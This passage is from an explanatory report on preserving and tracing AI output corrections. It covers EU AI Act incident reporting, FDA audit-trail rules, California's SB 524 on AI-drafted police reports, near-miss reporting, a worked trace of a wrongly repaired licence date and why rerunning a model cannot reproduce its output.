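A wrong repair can be reportable, because a repair program inside the product is part of the AI system and its mistake is a malfunction. The mistake must also lead to a harm on the law's list of reportable harms, which doesn't include losing a job offer. But the list does include breaches of fundamental rights. If the repair program failed mostly on the date formats that foreign-trained nurses use, the clinic might have discriminated unlawfully, which could be such a breach.

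The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider can send an incomplete report first. Without the raw output, it could easily reach the 15-day limit still not knowing whether its model or its repair program was responsible.

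After reporting, the provider must investigate. If a step in the investigation would alter the system in a way that could affect a later assessment of the causes, the provider must tell the authorities first. A quick fix can also destroy evidence of the causes, so the company should at least save the old version before fixing the date rule in response to the nurse's complaint.

Some reports go to the EU's AI Office instead of a national authority, mainly when the same company makes both the system and the general-purpose model inside it. Under the amendment, the AI Office can order such a company to keep data and documents that the office needs to check compliance. Such an order can't recover a raw output that the software never saved.

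### Two stricter rules

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rule on electronic records, 21 CFR 11.10(e), explicitly protects earlier versions. It requires time-stamped audit trails of the operator entries and actions that create, modify or delete a record, and adds: "Record changes shall not obscure previously recorded information." The audit trail must last at least as long as the record it describes.

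The rule covers electronic records that FDA regulations require or that companies submit to the agency, so it mostly applies to drug and device makers, their laboratories and organizations that run clinical trials. Since 2003, the FDA has used discretion in enforcing the audit-trail requirement, but companies must still follow the record-keeping rules for their products.

Suppose a drug laboratory's AI tool reads a tablet's weight as 52 mg and a second program changes it to 520 mg. If the laboratory had already saved the 52, the audit trail must preserve it. The rule is less clear if the change happens in memory a few milliseconds before anything is saved, because nobody has yet "recorded" the 52 and no operator made the change. The FDA's 2018 guidance on data integrity in drug manufacturing partly resolves this. It treats all data generated to satisfy a manufacturing requirement as part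 of the record and advises against storage that allows manipulation without creating a permanent record, so a laboratory that discarded the 52 would be taking a risk.

California's SB 524 applies to police reports that officers write wholly or partly with AI. Since January 1, 2026, each such report must disclose the use of AI, name the program and carry the officer's signature confirming the facts. The agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the official report. It must also keep an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and which recordings it drew on.

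Much of the argument about such laws has concerned Draft One, a product from Axon, which makes Tasers and many police body cameras. Draft One gives a transcript of the camera's audio to a language model, which writes a draft for the officer to edit. In July 2025, Matthew Guariglia and Dave Maass of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, reported that the draft disappeared once the officer had copied the text and closed the window. They quoted an Axon product manager who said the company designed it this way to spare customers "disclosure headaches". Without the draft, nobody could establish whether the model or the officer had written a false statement in the final report, and an officer questioned in court could blame the software.

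Axon replied in a statement to the news site Ars Technica that Draft One followed the way police had always written reports, keeping only the approved version. An officer has to review, edit and approve every report and remains responsible for it. Axon also said that a permanent audit trail shows when an officer has used the tool, and that the company would adapt the product as laws changed.

An AI-assisted report can contain text from both the model and the officer, and the first draft is the best evidence of which of them wrote a given sentence. Axon is right that police have never had to keep officers' unfinished drafts, but those drafts had only one author. If a witness says on camera that a man had no knife and the report states that he had one, the recording proves that the report is wrong. Only the first draft can show whether the model made the mistake and the officer missed it, or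 the officer added it. An audit trail that records the use of Draft One does not show who introduced the error.

Deleting drafts also masks errors. If officers correct the same kind of error every day and the drafts are deleted, the police department sees accurate reports and has no count of the errors.

If drafts are kept, defense lawyers may exploit harmless differences between the draft and the final report. SB 524 limits this risk by providing that a draft does not count as the officer's statement. The law probably doesn't cover corrections made inside the software, because if a program changes a name in the model's text before the officer sees it, the "first draft" would presumably be the version on the officer's screen.

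| | EU AI Act | 21 CFR 11.10(e) | SB 524 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | High-risk AI systems | Records under FDA rules | AI-assisted police reports in California |
| Earlier version must survive | Not expressly | Yes, once recorded | Yes, the first draft |
| Minimum period | Six months | As long as the record | As long as the official report |
| In effect in December 2026 | No (logging duties) | Yes | Yes |

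### Corrected faults as near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't, either by luck or because someone intervened. Airlines and hospitals collect reports of near misses to find hazards before anyone gets hurt.

In 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood their clearance while approaching Washington's Dulles airport, descended too early and hit a mountain ridge in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same ridge. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's.

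NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the US aviation regulator since 1976. Pilots and others report problems in confidence, and NASA removes their names before sharing what it learns. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for it. Norman's example of an airliner whose autopilot had hidden a fuel leak came from a report to this system.

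There is a good case for treating corrected AI faults the same way. Near misses are far more common than accidents, so they give investigators more to work with. *Reporting and preventing medical mishaps* (Barach and Small, 2000) puts the ratio at between 3 and 300 to one. A repair that works on one fault may also fail on a slightly different one. For example, a warning after the China Airlines 747's two earlier losses of thrust would have been useful. The European Commission describes early detection of risks as one aim of incident reporting, but a rule that requires reports only after harm has occurred delays that detection.

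Sharing would help AI companies for the same reason it would have helped TWA. If one gateway detects that a new version of a model has started cutting lists short, every other company that uses the model has the same problem and may not know it.

The main objection is the volume of reports. NASA receives roughly 100,000 aviation reports a year. In OpenRouter's published figures, a single model produced about 13,500 invalid replies, nearly all of which needed only a trivial repair. Macrae (2016), in *The problem with incident reporting*, argued that health care had already made the mistake of collecting huge numbers of reports and investigating too few of them.

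A pilot's report explains what the crew thought was happening, which is often the most useful part. A log entry for a missing bracket doesn't include that explanation. If companies had to report every correction, the easiest way to report fewer would be to stop logging them or stop making them.

These objections apply to reporting every correction individually, but not to reporting the dangerous ones. Companies could count routine formatting repairs and share the rates, as administrators do with computer memory errors. They could reserve individual reports for near misses, meaning faults that would probably have caused serious harm if luck or a final check had not stopped them. A payment program repairing a stray comma is not a near miss, but a repair program changing 0.5 mg to 5 mg is one if a pharmacist catches it. The dosage error is also more alarming than an ordinary model error because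 the corrector caused it.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organization whose reporting framework the Commission wants to align with, has a category for such cases called an AI hazard, which it defines as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, but Article 73 has no equivalent. Counts of corrections fit better under the AI Act's separate duty to monitor systems after sale. The Official Journal of the European Union text requires the Commission to publish guidance on that duty, with a template, by September 2, 2027.

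### Tracing one wrong result

An investigator of the nurse's case should start with the result as the recruiter received it. A copy saved on the day of the rejection is much better evidence than today's screen, because the software may have since regenerated the page with a newer version. The copy, or the record behind it, should carry a request identifier.

The investigator uses this identifier to find the raw output and everything that happened before and after it. Suppose the log shows that a program first turned the scanned CV into text and misread the zero in 2028 as a capital O:

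| Step | Received | Passed on |
|---|---|---|
| Scan reader | 14 March 2028 | 14 March 2O28 |
| Model | 14 March 2O28 | 14 March 2O28 |
| Repair program | 14 March 2O28 | null |
| Screening page | null | "License: none" |

The log entry records that version 3.1 of the repair program made the correction, using a rule that replaces unreadable dates with null. If there were no entry, the investigator could not conclude that the output was unchanged, because the program might have changed it without logging the change. Comparing the raw output with the delivered result would show whether it had.

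To decide where the fault lay, the investigator compares what each step received with what it passed on. The scan reader made the first error. The model copied its input exactly, as it was supposed to. The repair program then erased the only clue, and the screening page turned a missing value into a false statement about the nurse.

It helps to ask what would have happened if one step had worked differently. With a correct scan, the nurse would have passed. If the repair program had left the date alone, the recruiter would have seen "14 March 2O28" and almost certainly read it as 2028 without noticing the letter. So the tool caused the original error, but the repair and the page made it harmful. The company should change the repair program and the page first, because they will do the same to any other date the software can't read.

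The same comparison would blame the length cap and the repair for invoice A-118, and the tool for the rigged calculator's 57.

The investigator also has to find other people in the nurse's position. Searching the log for the same rule and version might turn up 212 applications out of 40,000. In 170 of them, the applicant had written something like "applied for", so null was a reasonable value. The other 42 contained real dates, and clinics had rejected nine of those applicants.

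This search finds only the dates that the repair program changed. If the scan reader turned another applicant's 2028 into 2023, the result was a readable date that had expired, and no program would have corrected it. To find such cases, somebody has to compare a sample of uncorrected results with the original CVs. Even if 300 comparisons turned up no errors, the true rate could still be about 1%, or 400 applications.

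### Why rerunning the model is a poor substitute

A company that didn't save the model's raw output can't reliably reproduce the repair by sending the nurse's CV through the software again. The repair program follows fixed rules, so version 3.1 will produce null every time it receives the same text. But the company would need that exact text, which is the model's original output.

The model itself may give a different answer to the same question. Most products choose each token partly at random, and turning this off doesn't guarantee identical results. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab gave a Qwen3 model the same question 1,000 times at the setting that always picks the most likely token, and got 80 different answers. The answers varied because servers process requests in groups whose size depends on how busy the server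 is. The group size changes the order in which the computer adds numbers, which changes the rounding. Occasionally the rounding difference changes which token is most likely.

A rerun may also use different software or data. The provider may have retired the model, as happened under Microsoft's schedule to the versions of GPT-4o behind its correction feature, or the gateway may send the request to a substitute model. If the company has updated its scan reader, the new version may read the zero correctly, and the rerun will then show a licensed nurse and no fault. An agent that searches a database or the web may get different data than it did the first time.

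Reruns are still useful for estimating how often a fault occurs. If a model makes a particular mistake in 1% of runs, an investigator needs 299 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once:

1 − 0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.95

Seeing the mistake would prove that the model can make it, but the nurse's own result could still have come from the scan reader or the repair program.
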